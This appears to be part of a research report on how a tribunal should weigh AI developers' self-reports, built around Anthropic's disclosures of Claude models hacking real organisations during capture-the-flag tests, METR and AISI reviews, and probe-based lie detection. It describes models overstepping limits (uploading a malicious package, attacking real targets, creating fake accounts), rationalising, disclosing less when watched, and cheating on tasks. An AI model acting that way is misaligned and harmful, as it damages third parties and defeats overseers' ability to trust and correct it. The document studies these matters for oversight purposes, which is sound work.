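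Whether a statement harms its author also depends on the charge. A company that blames its own faulty test environment weakens its defense against a charge of careless containment but strengthens its defense against a charge of building a reckless model. The fact-finder therefore has to consider each claim in a report separately and ask whom it helps in this dispute.

### What Anthropic changed between July and September

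Anthropic published two accounts of the same break-ins within six weeks, and the second was much harsher. The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system.

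Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the real internet as a simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm. On 9 September, it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. It now found recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

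| Statement in July | Effect on Anthropic's reputation | Position in September |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into three organisations' systems | Harmful | Stands, with a fourth incident added |
| Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system | Harmful | Stands |
| Mythos 5 believed that PyPI was part of a simulation | Helpful | Withdrawn as too strong |
| The newest model stopped once it saw that its target was real | Helpful | True of that run, but only 5.5 per cent of replays did so within ten actions |

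The statements that helped Anthropic were the ones that needed revision. Four statements from one company can't establish a rule, and Anthropic attributes the July errors to its hurry to disclose. But a hurried author with an interest in the result is likely to make such errors even without intending to mislead.

Anthropic has also made errors that counted against it. A day after publishing the September assessment, it corrected two details that had made the incidents look worse. The package had been available for less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and the research model had penetrated one neighbouring system rather than several. A developer has a stronger incentive to find and fix errors like these than errors that flatter it, so a damaging statement that it leaves in place has probably been checked to some extent by people motivated to find it wrong.

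Publishing the September findings carried legal and financial risks for Anthropic. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, said prosecutors would have to investigate if a hacked organisation filed a criminal complaint. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the assessment gives the difficulty of testing alignment as one reason Anthropic supports slowing frontier development, so evidence of misalignment supports a policy the company was already promoting. Kolochenko warned AI companies against using such incidents for marketing and fundraising.

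Anthropic should get more credit for candour in July than in September. In July, the two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. By September, it had agreed to give the transcripts to METR, and AISI had publicly reported a separate incident involving Mythos 5, so outsiders might well have reached the harsher conclusions themselves.

### The methods and Anthropic's confidence in them

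Anthropic used four methods in September. Staff read the models' written reasoning and actions. They paused transcripts partway through to ask the model questions. They edited transcripts, for example by adding evidence that the internet was real, and reran the model to see whether it acted differently. They applied two interpretability tools to the models' activations.

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about the reruns and the interpretability results, which depend more on technical choices. A tribunal might reasonably rank the methods differently, because the two that Anthropic trusts most require the model to know why it acted and to report it honestly. Taking models at their word was the mistake in July. The answers also changed with the question. Opus 4.7 said in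 75 per cent of its answers that it had authorisation to attack the real company, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

The reruns provide better evidence for the main accusation against Mythos 5. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to uploading the package, raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. In a separate test, copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own and judged 79 per cent of it to be a sign of a real system, compared with 1 per cent in the model's reasoning during the incident.

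Neither result depends on the model's account of its motives. Both compare conditions, and Anthropic says it has most confidence in such comparisons because they depend less on the calibration of the AI graders that classified the outputs. Staff couldn't check every classification by hand. The reruns were also partly artificial, because in the longer ones another Claude model invented the responses of outside systems.

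### The evidence from activations

The researchers used two interpretability tools to test whether the models privately doubted what they wrote. One was the text-generating tool from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word, such as "perhaps".

| Finding | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
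| Mythos 5: uncertainty words elevated where it called the environment simulated | 11.6% of word positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Mythos 5: a "this is real" signal in actions where it referred to a simulation | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| Mythos 5: stable signs of rationalization in answers that called its actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given |
| Research model: stable signs of rationalization in answers where it carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped |

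For the first two findings, the surrounding text expressed no such doubts, so the tools weren't simply repeating that text. A sign of rationalization counted as stable if it covered at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) in at least three of the five descriptions generated for the same answer.

Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for the 103 answers. In each one, the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued the attack afterwards. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may therefore just summarise the text. The comparison for the research model doesn't rule this out, because an answer where a model stops contains no argument for continuing.

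That comparison may also have been too small. The 210 answers came from 225 in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target. If the comparison group was the other 15, and signs of rationalization were just as common there, the chance of finding none would be about 48 per cent. The group would need 62 answers to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Because the results count against the company's model, a fact-finder has little reason to discount them for bias. They are still weak evidence because the tools can produce false details, nobody has published the tools' error rates for this use, and researchers who look for mismatches between activations and text will find a few by chance.

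### Why 11.6 divided by 8.2 isn't a likelihood ratio

Dividing 11.6 by 8.2 gives 1.4, and it is tempting to conclude that the finding favours hidden doubt by 1.4 to 1. Suppose the charge is that Mythos 5 attacked systems it suspected were real, so that sincere belief in a simulation counts as compliance. The ratio the fact-finder needs is

LR = P(a gap like this | the model sincerely believed it) / P(a gap like this | the model privately doubted it)

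The figures of 11.6 and 8.2 per cent both come from the model whose state of mind is in dispute, and they compare two kinds of text. At most, their ratio would help someone guess whether a position with elevated uncertainty words came from a sentence about the simulation or from the control text, but nobody disputes which text it came from. A sincere model might show the same gap, because any sentence arguing that something is simulated concerns an open question.

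The error gets worse if someone multiplies by 1.4 for each position. Twenty positions would then appear to favour hidden doubt by about 1,000 to 1. Neighbouring positions in one transcript aren't independent, so the relevant unit is the run.

To calculate the LR, researchers would need many runs in which they already knew whether the model had doubts. If a gap of this size appeared in 30 of 100 sincere runs and 60 of 100 doubting runs, the LR would be 0.5, or two to one in favour of hidden doubt. If it appeared in 30 of each, the LR would be 1. The other findings need the same baseline. Signals in 44 of 234 actions would mean little if the tool produced them just as often when a model correctly believed that it was in a simulation. The tool might do so whenever a simulated website looked realistic.

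Sincere runs are fairly easy to produce by putting the model in an obvious simulation. Doubting runs are harder to produce because a model that writes confidently on instruction may differ internally from one that does so unprompted. Anthropic's edited transcripts could provide a first check. If the uncertainty signal rose when researchers added evidence that the internet was real, even in reruns where the model's wording stayed confident, the tool would probably be tracking doubt.

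### The findings that favour Anthropic

The September assessment also reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, that the models never pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise, and that newer models behave better. These reassuring conclusions deserve the same reduced weight as a developer's other favorable findings about itself, even though they appear alongside serious admissions.

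Anthropic states flatly in the introduction that concealment never happened, but later says that it found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. The second claim is easier to defend, but its value as evidence depends on how often the review would have missed concealment, and Anthropic does not give that rate. If the review would have missed it half the time, and there was a 20 per cent chance that the company would have reported none whatever the review found, the likelihood ratio in favour of no concealment would be about 1.7.

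Another reason for caution is that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to ordinary questions, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. This suggests that the model said less when it expected humans to see the answer, although that is different from hiding evidence during an attack. However, Anthropic published a redacted transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can check that incident for concealment without relying on the company's summary. They can't do this for the other incidents.

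A developer's statement can contain both an admission and a defence, and the two can deserve different weight. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, although alignment tests had shown a small regression. The company now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It adds that it had imperfect information and that the regression was within normal variation between training runs. If a victim sued for negligence, a court could give the admission nearly full weight and still ask for the test results before accepting the defence.

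AISI's work on the separate incident gives some outside evidence about which findings are reliable. In that test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. AISI's own report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These findings closely match the most damaging part of Anthropic's September account.

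AISI's results give less support to the reassuring parts. In the PyPI reruns, a plain statement that the model had reached a live host on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. But when AISI edited the model's notes to say that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, the attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Differences between the scenarios could explain this, but the reassuring result from the first didn't hold in the second.

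The comparison with other models is also disputed. When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Järviniemi and colleagues agree that the problems are particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but found similar results in models from several companies. Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026). In its September assessment, Anthropic had already warned that its newer models caused harm in simulations only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

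AISI has interests of its own, because it ran the test and deliberately left internet access on. A finding that the model was at fault draws some attention away from that decision. But its post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves.

### Has METR reported?

METR doesn't appear to have published a report on its investigation of the four Anthropic incidents by early December 2026, so the investigation has neither confirmed nor changed the September findings. If the agreed eight weeks began on 9 September, they ended in early November unless the two sides extended them. We can infer almost nothing about the result from the delay, since a favourable report could take as long as a damaging one.

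Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out that METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is developing AI is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

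The incident investigation could go much further. In July Anthropic said it was discussing giving METR access to every transcript and permission to run the relevant models, which would let METR repeat the reruns with its own edits. According to The Decoder, METR has also argued that such investigations should establish what motives drove a model's misbehaviour and how training produced them. METR would contribute most by testing the claims about concealment and newer models, because Anthropic had the least incentive to look for errors in those claims.

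## How much weight does independent replication restore?

In the inspectors' case, the developer's clear report has an LR of 4.0 because there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer would have made it whatever the truth. If an outsider repeats the work and also gets a clear reading, the fact-finder can trust the result more. How much more depends on what the outsider repeated, since running the developer's script on the developer's files will reproduce the developer's mistakes along with its answer.

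### Four grades of replication

Independent replication means that a party the developer doesn't control repeats the test. The table grades replications by how much of the work and material is that party's own.

| What the outsider does | Doubts this removes | Doubts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's code on the developer's files | Invented or misreported results | Choice of traces, design of the probe, undisclosed attempts, origin of the activations |
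| Runs the developer's probe on traces the outsider chose | Choice of traces | Design of the probe, origin of the activations |
| Trains a new probe and runs it on activations the developer supplies | Design of the probe, undisclosed attempts | Choice of traces, origin of the activations |
| Trains a new probe and runs it on weights verified as the deployed model | All of the above | Faults that would mislead both sides' probes |

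Rerunning the same code on the same files should give the same number unless someone misreported it. A successful rerun therefore lowers r but doesn't count as a second test. If misreporting accounted for a quarter of the original r of 0.20, r falls to 0.15 and the likelihood ratio rises from 4.0 to 5.0.

An outsider can also check the stated error rates of the developer's probe by running it on new traces, if they know which traces contain lies. The new traces should differ from the developer's test set. In Jayabahu's game, testing a probe on more conversations with allies would never have revealed that it failed on conversations with rivals.

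An outsider who trains a new probe on activations supplied by the developer no longer relies on the developer's labels, layer or threshold. But the new probe can't detect a lie in a run the developer withheld, and the outsider can't tell from the activations alone whether they came from the model that spoke to the inspectors. An outsider with access to the weights can recompute the activations, ask the model new questions and test the probe on lies that this particular model is known to have told.

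Few outsiders get enough access to replicate a developer's interpretability research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors query the model for a few weeks or months and take the company's statements largely at face value, so they can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, they reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud. Auditors get full access to the weights and do thorough interpretability research only at the third level, which the paper described as very difficult at the time.

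### Faults that both tests share

Suppose the developer runs a second test of its own, and whatever might make the first report truth-independent would affect the second as well. Then

P(both clear | complied) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95² = 0.922

P(both clear | breached) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.202

LR = 0.922 / 0.202 ≈ 4.6

The second test has added almost nothing to the 4.0. If an outsider runs it instead, and the two tests have no fault in common, the likelihood ratios multiply:

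LR = (0.96 / 0.24) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 4.0 × 19 = 76

Two tests of the same model rarely have nothing in common. Let s be the probability of a shared fault, meaning a defect that would make both tests read clear whatever the truth. Both sides might have trained their probes on the same public examples of lying, or the model might have obfuscated activations that defeat both probes. Without a shared fault, the two tests behave as before, so

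LR = [s + (1 − s) × 0.96 × 0.95] / [s + (1 − s) × 0.24 × 0.05]

If s is 0.05, this is 0.9164 / 0.0614, or about 15. Both tests would clear about 61 of every 1,000 developers in breach, and the shared fault would be responsible for 50 of those. (This treats the shared fault as an addition to the developer's 20 per cent. Counting it as part of the 20 per cent gives almost the same answer.)

The LR of the pair has a ceiling of 1/s, for the same reason that the developer's report alone had a ceiling of 1/r₁.

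| Probability of a shared fault (s) | LR if both tests are clear | Ceiling (1/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | none |
| 0.01 | 42 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 |

Repeating the test can't raise the LR above the ceiling. With s at 0.05, a second outsider whose test has the same weakness raises the LR from 15 to 17, and a third lowers it slightly, as extra unanimous witnesses did in the line-up example. A further test with the same error rates that couldn't share the fault would multiply the 15 by 19, to about 280. A tribunal that can order one more test should therefore choose a different kind of test rather than another probe. One option is to rerun the model with edited transcripts, as Anthropic did in September.

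As with r, s should be estimated assuming breach. A fact-finder who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lying model's activations would defeat both probes should value the pair at only about 3.

Two sound probes can also tend to miss the same lies. The lowest correlation that Natarajan and colleagues found within their groups of similar probes was about 0.53. At that correlation, if the scores follow bell curves, an outsider's probe would miss about 26 per cent of the lies the developer's probe had missed, instead of the 5 per cent it would miss if the misses were independent. The LR of 76 would then fall to about 45 without any shared fault, and the LR of 15 to about 13.

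The outsider may also disagree with the developer. If the developer reports a clear reading and the outsider's probe raises a flag,

P(clear, then flagged | complied) = (1 − s) × 0.96 × 0.05

P(clear, then flagged | breached) = (1 − s) × 0.24 × 0.95

LR = 0.048 / 0.228 ≈ 0.21

Together, the outsider's flag and the developer's clear report favour breach by 4.75 to 1. The flag favours breach by 19 to 1, and the clear report favours no breach by only 4 to 1. The term 1 − s cancels, because a fault that makes both tests read clear can't have occurred if one of them raised a flag. Conflicting results from two neutral laboratories with the same error rates would have cancelled out, leaving a likelihood ratio of 1.

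An outsider can also be biased, particularly if the accuser hired it. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the outsider would report a flag whatever it found, the pair would favour breach by only 2.4 to 1.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. These reviews fall below the lowest grade in the table because METR did not set out to repeat Anthropic's experiments. It read Anthropic's reports and some private material, asked questions and drew on separate tests of its own.

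METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down reasoning about misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A follow-up question was enough to correct a claim that should affect a fact-finder's estimate of obfuscation.

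Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. METR also acknowledged that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that set out to game the review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* largely agrees with METR's review and an internal one, though not with every concern they raised.

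METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it listed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10 per cent of METR's runs, probably over twice as often as the previous model, although METR called the comparison loose. The missed cases are direct evidence about how often the tests fail to detect misbehaviour, though none of this showed dangerous goals.

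METR's most critical review came in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent.

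Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. Following up only the worrying answers resembles rerunning a probe only when it flags a problem. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

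METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate to support the report's conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months with no credible report of it automating a key field of research. In March, too, METR said it would have been less confident without the model's uneventful public release. Most of the weight METR added therefore came from evidence Anthropic didn't produce, and a fact-finder shouldn't count METR's agreement as a second clear reading of the same evidence.

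### An introspection result on other models

Researchers can also try to reproduce a developer's finding on a different model with public weights. One such finding bears on whether a model's statements about its own internal states have any value as evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a running model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials.

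An independent researcher then tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. In 400 trials, the model never met the full standard, which required it to report an injection immediately, name the concept and stay coherent. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability came from something particular to Anthropic's training.

But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a positive result from the same Llama model. Across 821 concepts, the model reported an injection in up to 31.7 per cent of coherent responses and named the right concept in up to 12.9 per cent. It raised no false alarms in 50 trials without an injection. Results were best when the concept was injected at layer 30, and detection was weakest at layer 70. The failed attempt had used layers 70 to 100 and only two concepts. It had also used a compressed copy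 of the model, because the researcher couldn't afford to run the full version.

A replication attempt can miss an ability that is there. If this one had, say, an 80 per cent chance of doing so, its null result would favour absence by only 1.25 to 1. The same problem arises when an outsider looks for deception in a developer's model and doesn't find it. Before giving that result much weight, a tribunal needs to know how often the outsider's method finds deception that is known to be there.

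Even where the experiment works, researchers disagree about what it measures. The injection might just make a model more likely to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald found some support for this. At one setting, Qwen, one of the models they tested, claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the layers they trusted most, however, it reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any control question.

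Another possibility is that models detect a disturbance without identifying it. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" about three quarters of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises related work in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input text.

Training may also teach models to deny what they detect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a smaller Qwen model usually denied detection in its answers, but the probabilities it assigned to possible answers showed signs of it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised a Gemma model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. Some of that paper's authors work at Anthropic, so it is a less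 independent check, but anyone can repeat the work because the models are public.

These experiments give a tribunal some reason to believe that a model can notice when something inside it has been disturbed, but much less reason to believe its account of what it was thinking. They are not direct evidence about Claude. Work on public models can show that a method is sound, but a reading from an accused developer's private model has to be checked on that model.

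### What makes an outsider less independent

An outsider who depends on the developer may also produce reports that are independent of the truth. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this, the outsider's clear reading has a likelihood ratio of 6.6 instead of 19. With s at 0.05, the combined likelihood ratio of the two clear readings falls from 15 to 11.

Payment is the most familiar cause. METR's standard policy is not to take payment for such work, although it used free computing credits at OpenAI. For their higher levels of auditing, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, set up through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Assessors would then depend less on any one company, but they would still depend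 on the industry.

The developer also usually decides what outsiders see and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short testing periods make evaluators more likely to miss problems, even if they are impartial.

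Control over publication is a more direct threat. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March and May reviews. It removed nothing from the May review, and METR says the one passage rephrased in the March review didn't affect its main conclusions. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information. Even an unused veto matters, because the public might never learn of a blocked review. The risk was smaller here because Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way.

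The developer can also refuse access next time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Whatever the reason for that decision, an assessor who needs the developer's permission to test the next model has a motive to soften criticism of this one. This should worry a fact-finder most when the assessor's findings are reassuring. METR's criticism in May is more credible because METR had something to lose by publishing it.

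Conditions for outside assessors are improving in some places. METR says the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier assessors had received. The Decoder notes that the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so wider access didn't lead to a uniformly flattering account.

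### The cost of replication and the risk to secrets

A developer may object that this is too expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level costs $1 million or more. They put the highest levels at several million dollars a year. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so the objection is strong in a small case.

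But those figures are for auditing a company, and a tribunal usually needs to answer one question about one model. It can also skip replication when no result would change the outcome. If the odds of compliance before any test are 1 to 100, two readings that indicate compliance and together have an LR of 15 still leave breach far more likely. At 1 to 10, the developer's report alone leaves breach more likely, but a matching reading from an outsider would bring the odds to 3 to 2 in favour of compliance. At even odds, the developer's report makes compliance more likely by 4 to 1, but an outsider's flag would change that to 4.75 to 1 in favour of breach. Replication is most useful in disputes like these last two.

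The other objection, which Charnock and colleagues take seriously, is that outsiders could leak or steal secrets. Someone who can copy the weights can take the whole model, and even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal details of its design. However, an outsider can analyse activations without taking the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the outsider can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. Companies in other industries already protect secrets from visiting auditors with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) itself accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence of method.

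Secure enclaves go further by running a program in a sealed part of a computer, where the machine's operator can't look inside, and producing a cryptographic record of what ran. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which AISI tested an open model that stood in for one of Anthropic's. By 2026, testers had used the technique on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, a non-profit auditing group, and Singapore's AI safety institute put unpublished questions to the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions or answers to Google DeepMind.

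That pilot examined a model's answers. To run a probe, the enclave would also have to record activations, apply the outsider's classifier and release only the score. The largest models pose another obstacle because they need many linked machines, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes extending the method to such clusters as future work.

The enclave's record also doesn't prove that the tested model is the one the inspectors encountered. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the system halts if anyone changes the weights during a test, but a developer could load the wrong weights at the start. The developer could rule this out by giving a regulator a digital fingerprint of each model's weights on release, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The outsider could then compare fingerprints before testing. The developer would also have to keep the weights.

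Secrecy on both sides also protects the outsider's probe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer can't train its model to behave well on a particular test if it never learns what the test contains. If the outsider keeps a probe inside an enclave, the developer can't train against it directly, which lowers s in this dispute and lets the outsider reuse the probe in the next one.

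## Where could the size of the discount come from?

The 0.2 used for r in the inspectors' case was only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI developers report clear readings regardless of the truth, so a fact-finder has to borrow a figure from another field or have someone measure one. The choice matters because r₁ sets the ceiling on the discounted LR.

### Experts who know which side hired them

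In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' case files on two standard risk scales. Everyone scored the same offenders, but half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers created this belief by having a retired lawyer meet with the experts for about 15 minutes and claim to represent one side or the other.

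On a checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairings. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large less than 3 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller on the other scale, which is more standardised. Psychologists call this tendency to favour the hiring side adversarial allegiance. The experts didn't recognise it in themselves, and when they saw the results, the older and newer experts blamed each other.

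The largest gap between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. An effect like this shifts a score without guaranteeing the verdict, so it should be counted in the error rates and not in r. Suppose the choices made by a developer's staff lower every score from their probe by half that gap, or 0.425 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, the miss rate rises from 5 to 11 per cent and the LR of a clear reading falls from 19 to 8.8. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that allegiance affects probe design as much as it affects psychologists' scores.

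The effect of allegiance also varies with the task. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. The side that had supposedly hired them made no significant difference to their overall ratings, though the study could have missed a small effect. The supposed employer did affect which evidence they stressed, and a structured method for comparing hypotheses didn't correct this. A tribunal might therefore find bias in a developer's commentary even when the reported score is sound.

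These experiments assigned people to sides at random, so they exclude any bias that comes from each side choosing its own experts. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any party. A developer chooses its staff and often its outside assessors, so the bias in a real dispute could be larger than in an experiment.

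### Why a sponsorship effect is not an r

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on research by interested parties. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference, and the industry studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). A developer's report could likewise pass a checklist of good practice and still be biased.

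The 1.27 ratio can't be turned into a value for r without knowing how many of the accused developers were in breach, because it compares favourable results across all products, good and bad, whereas r₁ concerns only developers in breach. Suppose half of all accused developers had complied. A neutral test with error rates of 5 per cent would clear 50 per cent of them, and 1.27 times that is 63.5 per cent, which requires an r of 0.27 if r₀ and r₁ are equal. If 80 per cent had complied, the same ratio would imply an r of 0.90, and if 20 per cent had, an r of 0.08.

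Sponsors also choose what to study. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that drug companies tend to test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones, which makes their results look better even if they report every trial honestly. To remove this effect, Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in one of three with other funding. Across the dataset, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker was a sponsor.

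Most of that gap arose because companies' unfavourable trials went unpublished, and it was smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. This supports registering a developer's tests. But the 49 per cent increase in apparent effectiveness is an average shift in results, and doesn't measure how often a sponsor would have reported success for a drug that didn't work.

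### Studies that compare reports with the truth

To estimate r₁, researchers need cases in which they know that the honest answer was unfavourable. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) approximates this by comparing the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published. Companies must register trials with the FDA before using them to seek approval for a drug, and must report the results using methods fixed in advance.

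The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those as positive. Of the other 36, journals published 11 as if they were positive and three as not positive, and never published the remaining 22. Someone reading only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51 per cent. Learning that a trial was published as positive therefore multiplied the odds that the FDA had judged it positive by 3.2 (37/38 divided by 11/36). Learning that a trial was unpublished multiplied the odds that the FDA had not judged it positive by 23.

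An accused developer may be unable to stay silent, so the relevant comparison may be with the unfavourable trials that were published. Of those 14 trials, 11 were presented as successes. If a developer behaved the same way, a report from it that found no problem would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies, researchers or journal editors were responsible for the pattern, so these figures don't measure the companies' conduct alone.

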